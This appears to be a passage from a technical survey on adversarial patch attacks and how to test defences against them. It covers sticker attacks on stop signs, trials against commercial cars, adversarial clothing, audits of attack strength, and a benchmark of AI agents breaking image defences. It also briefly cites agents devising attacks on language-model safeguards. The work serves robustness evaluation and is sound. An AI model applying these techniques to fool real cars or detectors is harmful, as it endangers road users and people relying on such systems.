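Printers reproduce a limited set of colours $Q$. Attackers often add a penalty to the loss, the non-printability score, which compares each colour $c$ in the patch with every colour in that set:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{c}\;\prod_{q\in Q} |c-q|$$

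The product is zero as soon as one printable colour matches, so the penalty pushes the patch towards colours that print accurately.

Distance and angle determine how many pixels the patch occupies. For a camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels, a patch of width $w$ at distance $d$, turned by an angle $\theta$, appears about

$$\frac{F\,w\cos\theta}{d}$$

pixels wide. With $F = 1000$, a 25-centimetre patch is 50 pixels wide at 5 metres and 10 pixels wide at 25 metres. Turning it by 60 degrees halves its width. Shade and glare change its brightness and contrast, and a moving camera goes through many of these conditions within seconds. Attackers prepare for this with EOT, by optimising the patch over many simulated views.

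### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced RP2, the sticker attack that He and colleagues later compared with DorPatch. It looks for the sticker content $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\odot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f(x+T_x(M\odot\delta)),\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

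where the mask $M$ confines the stickers to part of the sign, $T_x$ turns and scales them with the sign in photograph $x$, and $\hat y$ is the target label. The photographs include real ones from different distances and angles, because simulated changes may miss physical effects.

In the laboratory stage of the trial, the researchers photographed a stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the network recognised the clean sign from the same position. In the road stage, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame. Black and white stickers made one network classify the sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames. On another network, similar stickers produced "speed limit 80" in 80% of the images and 87.5% of the frames. Stickers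 shaped like graffiti succeeded from only 10 of the 15 positions. All five failures were at 5 or 10 feet, so moving closer does not always help the attacker.

These were white-box attacks on two small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, and they cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. With partly random crops, the first network gave the target label in about 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90%.

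A car has to find the sign without such help. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and Eykholt and colleagues then extended RP2 to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a similar debate over whether any attack would survive realistic changes of view. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its network.

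### Simulating real signs

Field trials are slow and hard to repeat, so Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP*, a benchmark that draws digital patches onto photographs of 14,651 real road signs.

1. Fit a polygon or ellipse to the outline of the sign and pick four reference points. Triangular signs provide only three.
2. Use these points to compute the perspective change that maps a flat, front-facing sign onto the one in the photograph.
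3. Estimate the lighting from the sign's own pixels. The brightness $\beta$ is the value that 20% of them fall below, and the contrast $\alpha$ is the distance from there to the value that 80% fall below.
4. Replace the patch $P$ by $\alpha P+\beta$ and draw it onto the sign.

If a black patch pixel becomes 0.1 and a white one 0.5 on a shaded sign, the patch keeps 40% of its contrast. All these steps have usable gradients, so an attacker can optimise the patch through them.

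To check the realism, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. The perspective method placed the patch's corners with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for shifting and scaling. The colours were still off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table compares a simplified version of REAP (11 sign classes) to a conventional simulation that pastes a drawn sign onto random backgrounds. It shows the percentage of signs detected without the patch that the detector, Faster R-CNN, missed or mislabelled with the patch.

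| Patch, in inches | Normal training, drawn signs | Normal training, REAP | Adversarial training, drawn signs | Adversarial training, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 × 10 | 73.1 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| One, 10 × 20 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 23.5 |
| Two, 10 × 20 | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 53.6 |

The conventional simulation overstates the attack in every row. Much of the gap comes from lighting. Removing the lighting step raised attack success on REAP by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 points for another detector, YOLOF. The perspective step had less effect.

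Hingun and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be enough against real patches. For Faster R-CNN, the table supports this only for the smallest patch. The attack also used one patch per class of sign, and optimising a patch for each sign raised the 5.1% success rate to 16.0%. A third detector, DINO, did much better after adversarial training, when attacks with the largest patches succeeded 4.3% of the time. But on the full benchmark it missed 9.4% of clean signs and only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to the patches from training. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which a different attack could exploit.

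REAP shows each sign from a single viewpoint, whereas *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) rebuilds a scene in three dimensions from photographs, attaches the patch to an object in it and renders the result from any position. Yuan and Zhang compared these renderings with printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, using about 305 photographs per scene. The classifier they attacked was a vision transformer. The flat overlay in the table is the usual method of distorting a patch and pasting it into the picture. The table gives success rates in percent.

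| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| All photographs | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Over all photographs, the flat overlay's predicted success rate is wrong by only 6.5 points, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. From close up and to the side, the printed patch almost never worked, while the overlay predicted success in 60% of cases. The rebuilt scene is much more accurate there, but it overestimates the patch's success beyond 3 metres, where the object has few pixels. At steep angles, the printed patch's success rate rises from 0.2% close up to 66.9% beyond 3 metres. Geometry alone is unlikely to explain this rise. The seven objects differ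 in size, so each row of the table may reflect which objects make up most of its photographs.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tests printed patches on cut-outs at many distances and angles, and also describes their performance as erratic.

### Attacks on commercial cars

The broadest test of deployed systems described here is by Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They chose the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from networks other than those used to create the attacks: RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. Under the original test conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, while their version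 of SIB exceeded its published rate by 24 points.

The researchers computed each of the three attacks on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They tested four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which car gave which result, to protect the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five recognition functions to test. With three attacks and two detectors, this made 30 combinations.

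The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty parking roof in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every clean sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5 succeeded every time against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original papers. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed in all ten of its combinations.

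One likely reason is memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. If the car needs $t$ seconds to register a sign, sees it from distance $d$ and drives at speed $v$, it gets $m = d/(vt)$ chances. With $h_j$ for the probability that the attack hides the sign at chance $j$, and $a_j$ for the probability that a fake sign registers, the model is

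$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

If a system has five chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance succeeds in 33% of approaches, because it must work all five times. A fake sign that registers 20% of the time at each chance succeeds in 67%, because it needs to register only once.

The researchers applied this model to outdoor measurements on academic detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of $t$ up to one second. The table shows percentage success rates for hiding a stop sign.

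| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car without sign memory also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the attacks fooled has sign memory. Even before accounting for memory, FTE's transfer rate was far below the 89.8% published for academic detectors. The model also treats the chances as independent, although the sign and the lighting stay the same throughout an approach, so it probably underestimates how well the attacks work.

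The low speed may have helped the cars detect the sign. Covering 30 metres takes about 13 seconds at 5 mph and 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If $t$ is one second and the attack has a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance to detect it, the model gives the attack a success rate of 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

The trial is good evidence that these printed signs seldom work on these cars in good light, but much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve. The researchers had no access to the cars' networks and tried six altered versions of each sign, none designed to account for the memory. Someone who bought the car could keep adjusting a sign until it worked. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three times in one case out of eight. The trial on cars did not include fake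 signs, which the model predicts are the greater danger. The estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023 counts all sales of five brands, although the researchers tested at most one car model from each.

### Printed attacks on defended networks

Physical tests of defences are smaller still. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares eleven defences, and its physical test used 30 printed patches and 540 frames taken with one phone, at 3, 6 and 9 metres and five light levels. The patches, distances and light levels make 450 combinations, so few of them can have been photographed from several angles. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, and did better in brighter light. Most defences that had done well in digital tests also did well here, including *Local Gradients Smoothing*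 and NAPGuard. PAD did not, because it often mistook the person for a patch and masked them. Adaptive attacks were tested separately, so the physical results show how the defences cope with real cameras, but not with an attacker who knows the defence.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to an adaptive test. They optimised a pattern for a shirt and trousers against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once, one undefended, one adversarially trained, and one protected by FNC, which limits unusually strong internal features. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. The table shows the percentage of the time the detector missed them in these clothes and in a set optimised only against the undefended detector.

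| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD, which looks for high entropy and strong gradients | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Three of these defences look useful against the fixed attack, but none does against the other clothes. *Local Gradients Smoothing*, IDBD and Jedi were not among the versions the pattern was optimised for, so clothes designed against them might work even better. Jedi scored best of all nine defences in the digital test of the same pattern but came only fifth with real clothes. Zhang and colleagues attribute its digital score to unrealistic rendering.

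NAPGuard removed printed patches in the other trial but made no difference here, perhaps because it was trained on patches, not on patterns that cover the whole body. Such clothes arguably fall outside the threat model of defences designed for small patches, but a person can easily wear them.

The number of frames exaggerates the amount of evidence in these trials. All of Zhang and colleagues' rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 frames, or 64 per person. Frames of one person in one outfit resemble each other. If $n$ frames come in groups of $k$ and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

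$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With $\rho = 0.5$, which is only a guess, the 128 frames are worth about four trials, and so are He and colleagues' 1,000 frames of two printed street signs. The 540 frames of 30 patches are worth about 57. More people, objects and printed copies would add far more information than longer videos.

The proofs behind certified defences allow any pixel values inside the patch, so printing errors and lighting on the patch do not weaken them. The main physical question is whether real patches are larger than the proofs assume. REAP's smallest patch, 10 inches square, covers about 8% of a tight square crop around a 36-inch stop sign, while the certificates for German road signs assume 2.4% of the image. Zhou and colleagues cite stickers and attacks on commercial cars as reasons for MRCert, but their main experiments digitally add squares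 covering 0.5% or 2% of the picture.

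## Audits of the tests themselves

An attack may change few labels because it is too weak, rather than because the defence works. Testers have usually learned this only when someone built a stronger attack, so several groups have looked for ways to test whether an attack is strong enough. Their image experiments mostly use faint changes to the whole picture, and none use patches, but many of the methods also apply to patches.

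### Six ways an attack can fail

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists what can go wrong in the steps of a standard gradient attack. For each failure, it gives a remedy and a warning sign that a program can detect.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
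| Lost success | The attack passed through an adversarial image but returned a later one that isn't adversarial | Return the best image found |
| Stopping too early | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The image fools the network that was attacked but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| Stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

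To detect an early stop, they track $\hat L^{(t)}$, the best loss the attack has reached by step $t$. After $n$ steps, the share of its total progress that came in the last ten is

$$D = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\right|}{\max_t \hat L^{(t)} - \min_t \hat L^{(t)}}$$

and a value of 1% or more is a warning. If the loss changed by 5 over the whole attack and by 0.4 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 8% and the attack needs more steps.

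The order of the checks saves time. The tester first looks for missing or noisy gradients on about ten images, because either would make a full run pointless. After the run, the tester checks for lost successes, early stops and wrong targets. If the attack still fails and no other check explains why, the tester tries the unlimited attack.

Nobody had noticed the problem of lost successes before this work, although it affected the projected gradient descent code in the four most used attack libraries. The researchers retested seven defences on 100 images each. Most of these defences were already known to be weaker than reported. The table shows accuracy under attack in percent.

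| Defence | Original attack | Main warnings | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | no usable gradient | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | noisy gradient, lost successes | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | noisy gradient, early stop | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | early stop, after 10 steps | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | wrong target | 1 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | 77 | early stop, flat region | 1 |
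| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75 | early stop, flat region | 3 |

An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one served as controls. Neither set off a warning, and they kept 0% and 48% accuracy.

Pintor and colleagues also ran the self-adjusting gradient method from AutoAttack with each of its two losses. Against defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the difference of logits ratio. Against the first of the two detectors, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the other loss. Testing both defences with the same loss would therefore have greatly overstated the robustness of one of them.

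The wrong-target warning applies to every test that uses a fixed attack. In its first test, *Local Gradients Smoothing* raised accuracy against 2% patches from 11.0% to 70.9%, so on at least 59.9% of the images the patch fooled the undefended network but not the defended one. That pattern is the warning sign, and it means that the tester hasn't yet attacked the defence. It doesn't mean that the defence is weak, because a defence that really works would produce the same pattern.

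The results of the unlimited attack are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six adversarially robust networks. It failed on two to five images out of ten for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. They call the published evaluations of these networks unreliable, but they did not build better attacks to show that accuracy was lower than reported. For patches, the equivalent check is to let the patch cover the whole picture. An attacker could then submit a photograph of something else, so an attack that still can't change the label is probably faulty.

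A test that triggers no warnings may still be too weak. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has no bugs.

### The path of an attack

These checks rely heavily on the course of an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examined whether it also indicates robustness, using a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Durgule trained the network in three ways and recorded all 20 steps of projected gradient descent on 3,000 correctly labelled images per version. The table shows accuracy in percent. The limits are the largest allowed change per pixel value.

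| Training | Clean | Attack, limit 0.1 | Attack, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 |

The loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, to 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. Durgule concludes that loss curves can't be used to distinguish networks whose robust accuracy differs by almost 60 points. But the curves come from the attack with a limit of 0.1, at which the two networks are about equally robust, so one would expect similar curves. The 60-point gap appears only at a limit of 0.2.

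The gradients support the paper's title better. At the start of the attack with limit 0.1, the cosine between consecutive gradients averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2, even though their accuracy under this attack was nearly the same. Ye et al. and Zou et al. both used low cosines to explain why their networks resist attacks. Durgule's result comes from one small architecture, but it suggests that measuring the cosine can't replace testing with a stronger attack.

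Durgule found that the step at which the label first changes separates the networks best. This is partly true by definition, because the share of images that survive all 20 steps is the accuracy under that attack, so the measure adds only the timing of the failures.

### Planting an adversarial image

Warning signs are indirect evidence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a direct test. The tester alters the defended network so that an adversarial image certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it. The procedure for each clean image $x$ and limit $\varepsilon$ is as follows.

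1. Make many random variations of $x$ that stay well inside the limit, and one or more that lie exactly on it.
2. Run them all through the defended network without its last layer, $f^*$, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer $g$ that gives the inner images, including $x$, the label 0 and the images on the limit the label 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
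4. Run the original attack on the new classifier $g(f^*(\cdot))$, starting from $x$.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack had steps, for comparison.

Every image on the limit is now an adversarial image for $x$, and the gradients the attack gets from $f^*$ are unchanged. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95.

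The researchers applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven, so these two cases best show what the test can do. For one of these, *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, the original attack scored 0.04. The researchers then found that a mistake in the attack's code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the mistake and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.2% to at most 1%.

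The other unbroken defence rejects images that it classifies as adversarial. Detectors of this kind need two versions of the test. The regular test plants an image that the detector accepts. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may still pass this test, because a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the new one. The inverted test therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, which the attack has to find. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. An attack that also imitated the internal features of a normal image scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

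The test missed two flawed evaluations. In the first, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected an error. The planted classifier always labels the clean image correctly, so the two labels match and the test could not expose this mistake. In the second, random changes found the planted image more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if random search does much worse at that difficulty.

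An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that had broken defences scored below 0.95. The score matters when an attack finds no adversarial examples.

To adapt the test to patches, a tester could paste a few hundred random patches into an image and train the new layer to single out one of them. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its last layer, which is normally enough to separate one point from a few hundred others. Masking defences would cause a problem, though. If the defence $h$ always covers the patch completely, two patches $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the same location $l$ give

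$$f^*\big(h(A(x,p_1,l))\big) = f^*\big(h(A(x,p_2,l))\big)$$

and no layer can tell them apart. The tester would have to skip such images, which are the ones on which the defence works best, and should report how many there were.

### One attack, several versions

Most testers download an attack from a library. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and the original researchers' code. They used five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with fewer implementations tested on ImageNet. Each attack was allowed a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. The benchmark kept the best image each attack found, so a success still counted if later steps undid it.

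They looked for the smallest change that causes an error, and from this they drew a curve of accuracy against the permitted change. For each image, they also took the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. Together these give the curve of an ideal combined attack. If $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the change at which the combined attack reaches 0% accuracy, and $A_i$ and $A^*$ the areas under the curves of attack $i$ and the combined attack, the score is

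$$\xi_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 units, and the areas are 4.5 for the attack and 3 for the combination. Clean accuracy times $\varepsilon_0$ is 9, so the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds scores 0%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over the networks.

The self-adjusting method from AutoAttack was among the best attacks in the benchmark, but some versions of it were among the worst.

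| Size of change measured by | Dataset | Better version | Worse version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | CIFAR-10 | original, 90.9% | ART library, 26% | one random start or five |
| Total squared change | ImageNet | AdvLib library, 95.9% | original, 36.2% | loss function |
| Largest change | ImageNet | AdvLib library, 97.0% | original, 39.1% | loss function |

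The first gap partly reflects the benchmark's rules. Five starts used up the permitted passes before the attack had tried smaller changes, but restarts would normally help a tester who had no cap. The other two gaps come from the default loss function, which was cross-entropy in the original researchers' code and the difference of logits ratio in AdvLib. Few papers would mention this setting. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by members of the same group, advises testers to check an attack's code before relying on it.

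For local distortions, the most relevant results concern attacks that change as few values as possible. On ImageNet, a recent gradient attack called σ-zero scored 99.8%, while a version of projected gradient descent for the same task scored 39.2%. Croce and colleagues had found that random search worked better than such a version of projected gradient descent for scattered pixels. It may not work better than σ-zero, which is several years newer than their result. AttackBench can't be used to compare the two because it leaves out attacks that work without gradients, such as random search.

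A high score means only that an attack did about as well as the best of those tested. If a defence masks its gradients well enough to stop all the attacks, even a poor attack can score close to 100%. No single attack reached 100% on average, which supports running several, as AutoAttack does.

### AI agents as attackers

Even a well-implemented standard attack can be poorly suited to a particular defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns networks with extra "dummy" classes, to which attacked images can safely be assigned. AutoAttack left one such network with 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack aimed at both the true class and its dummy class reduced accuracy to 32.0% in 100 steps, and a longer version reduced it to 29.5%.

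Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such tailoring can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI agents can do it. These agents are language models that can read files, write and run code, and respond to the results. Each agent got a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images whose changes stayed within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 per pixel value. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

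The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, in code that researchers had published. Another 24, from a self-study course, are known defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The table shows the percentage that agents broke. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the preprint of March 2025 and the others from the final version of July 2025.

| Agent | Course code | Research code |
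|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

In the preprint, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four tasks. The figures below show how many of the 51 research implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each task, and therefore where it got stuck.

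1. Write a function that runs the defence on an image and returns class probabilities: 31.
2. Make this function differentiable: 22.
3. Take one step of the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient is useful: 13.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps: 11.

The agent failed on 20 defences before it had computed any gradients. None of the models in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures were closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one it made up, the sum of the input pixels, whose gradient doesn't give an attack a useful direction. When the gradient looked usable but was masked, the agent never found the right remedy.

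The gap between the two columns therefore reflects both the difficulty of running untidy old code and the difficulty of working out how to attack it. The course code removes most of the first difficulty, but results on it may overstate the agents' skill at the second, since some of them may have seen solutions to the exercises in training. For research defences, Carlini and colleagues gave the agent the paper that had already broken the defence, and success hardly improved.

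The scoring rule does not fully measure what agents can do. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 45% true robust accuracy cannot count as broken, however good the attack, so the highest possible score is probably below 100%. The rule is also lenient, because an attack that lowers accuracy from 90% to 44% counts as a full success even if a better one would lower it to zero. The benchmark's code may also differ from a defence's best version, so a successful attack on the benchmark does not prove that the best version can be broken.

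These results make it hard to maintain that every adaptive attack needs a human expert. The best single agent's success on research code rose from 21% to 30% between March and July 2025. The models behind those figures are now well over a year old, and today's agents can probably do considerably better. In a neighbouring field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models' safeguards that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

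Attacks by agents are also cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the preprint, so a developer could run one before publishing a defence. But a failed attack would be weak evidence that the defence is robust unless the agent also found a planted adversarial image.

AutoAdvExBench contains no patch attacks. An agent attacking a patch defence would also have to choose the patch's position, and many of these defences use thresholds and masks that make the second task, differentiation, difficult. But BPDA already handles most such steps, including the mask in Digital Watermarking.

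### When success is hard to define

Carlini and colleagues chose image defences partly because a program can check the result by counting the wrong labels and measuring the changes to the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research has moved from small, well-defined problems like these to large language models, where it is harder to say what counts as a successful attack and to test a defence.

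Their argument applies only weakly to a digital patch on a photograph. "One square of 32 by 32 pixels, any content, any position" is as precise as a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The correct label is known, and for some images PatchCleanser can prove that no such patch will succeed. Nobody can prove the equivalent for an open-ended conversation. The patch evaluations that went wrong did so because the attacks were weak, not because anyone disagreed about what counted as success.

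Tests become harder to audit as the threat model loosens. If a patch must "look natural", people have to judge whether it does, as 28 participants did in Dutta and Zhang's test. In physical trials, no one can search all combinations of light, distance and camera. With vision-language models, testers must also decide how to score refusals, and no check on the attack can settle that.

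## An evaluation protocol worked through from start to finish

Most published guidance on testing defences comes as checklists. Carlini and colleagues sort theirs into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases, and warn readers not to follow it blindly. They write that a useless defence could satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Madry, Makelov and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, fails at least one.

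Official guidance agrees with them on the main points. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call for testing with strong adaptive attacks and ask researchers to try to break their own defences. They also complain that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare. NIST (2026) has since introduced TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for tailoring evaluations to particular kinds of AI system.

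Suppose a laboratory has built a defence that finds patches and repaints them. A detector gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for belonging to a patch. A diffusion model then repaints every pixel that scores above 0.5, starting from new random noise each time, and ResNet-50 classifies the result. All figures for this defence are invented.

### 1. State the threat model

The laboratory claims that its defence protects a 224 by 224 pixel image against one square patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels, with any content and at any position. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, who may submit the same image ten times. The attacker knows all the weights and the threshold, but not the random noise.

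Carlini and colleagues let a defence rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Fresh noise meets both conditions. A secret threshold fails the second, since even the attacker in Hayes's test could estimate his thresholds by trial and error.

A tester who wants to protect a real system should also consider what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The laboratory therefore adds plain black squares and blurred squares to its tests. Both fall within the threat model, which allows any content.

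### 2. Freeze the defence and hold material back

Before the final test, the laboratory fixes the weights, the threshold and the number of denoising steps, and publishes them with the code. Carlini and colleagues recommend including a single command that runs the whole defence on an image. They report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing them.

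Freezing the threshold before the test also prevents a statistical error. Suppose the laboratory tries ten thresholds on the same 400 images and reports the best score, and all ten have a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best score would on average be 3.5 points too high. The errors partly coincide because the images are the same, so the bias is smaller, but it is always in the defence's favour.

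The laboratory tunes its defence on ImageNet training images, using ResNet-50 and the patches of Brown and Karmon. It holds back other images, a vision transformer, the GTSRB road signs and two distortions (faint patches and pairs of small squares) for the final test. Kang and colleagues likewise hold back the six attacks in ImageNet-UA. A NIST programme announced in July 2026 similarly tests models on datasets that their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

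Of the two held-out distortions, only the faint patch in one square lies within the threat model, so a failure there disproves the laboratory's claim. A failure on the two separate squares only shows where the protection ends. If the laboratory repairs the defence after either failure, it needs new held-out distortions for the next final test.

### 3. Choose the cells of the test grid

The full grid of six distortion types, four networks and three datasets has 72 cells. If the adaptive attack takes 500 steps, averages over 20 noise samples per step and runs on 1,000 images, each cell requires 10 million forward and backward passes. At a tenth of a second each, one cell would take about 12 days on one graphics processor, and the full grid would take more than two years.

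The smallest design starts from one main cell and changes one factor at a time, for a total of 11 cells. It misses failures that depend on a combination of factors. In Fu and colleagues' tests, for example, ResNet-50 had 24.0% accuracy when the attacker controlled one block and 0.4% when the attacker changed scattered pixels. DeiT-S had 6.3% against the block. If the effects of changing the model and changing the attack added up, DeiT-S would have −17.3% accuracy against scattered pixels, but it had 6.8%, well above ResNet-50.

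A better design covers every pair of factors. Number the distortions $i$ from 0 to 5, the networks $j$ from 0 to 3 and the datasets $s$ from 0 to 2, and test each distortion on each network with the dataset

$$s = (i+j) \bmod 3$$

This takes 24 cells, or about five weeks on eight processors. Every distortion meets every network and every dataset, and every network meets every dataset. A tester can then estimate how much each factor matters on average by fitting

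$$a_{ijs} \approx \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_s$$

where $\mu$ is the overall accuracy and the other terms are the effects of the distortion, the network and the dataset. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use statistical models to separate sources of variation in the scores of language models. For a patch defence, a cell far below the fitted value is a good place to look for a combination that breaks it.

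The laboratory can run fixed attacks on all 72 cells, and it uses any remaining time to run adaptive attacks on the cells that look worst. It should leave these extra results out of any average, because it chose those cells for their low scores.

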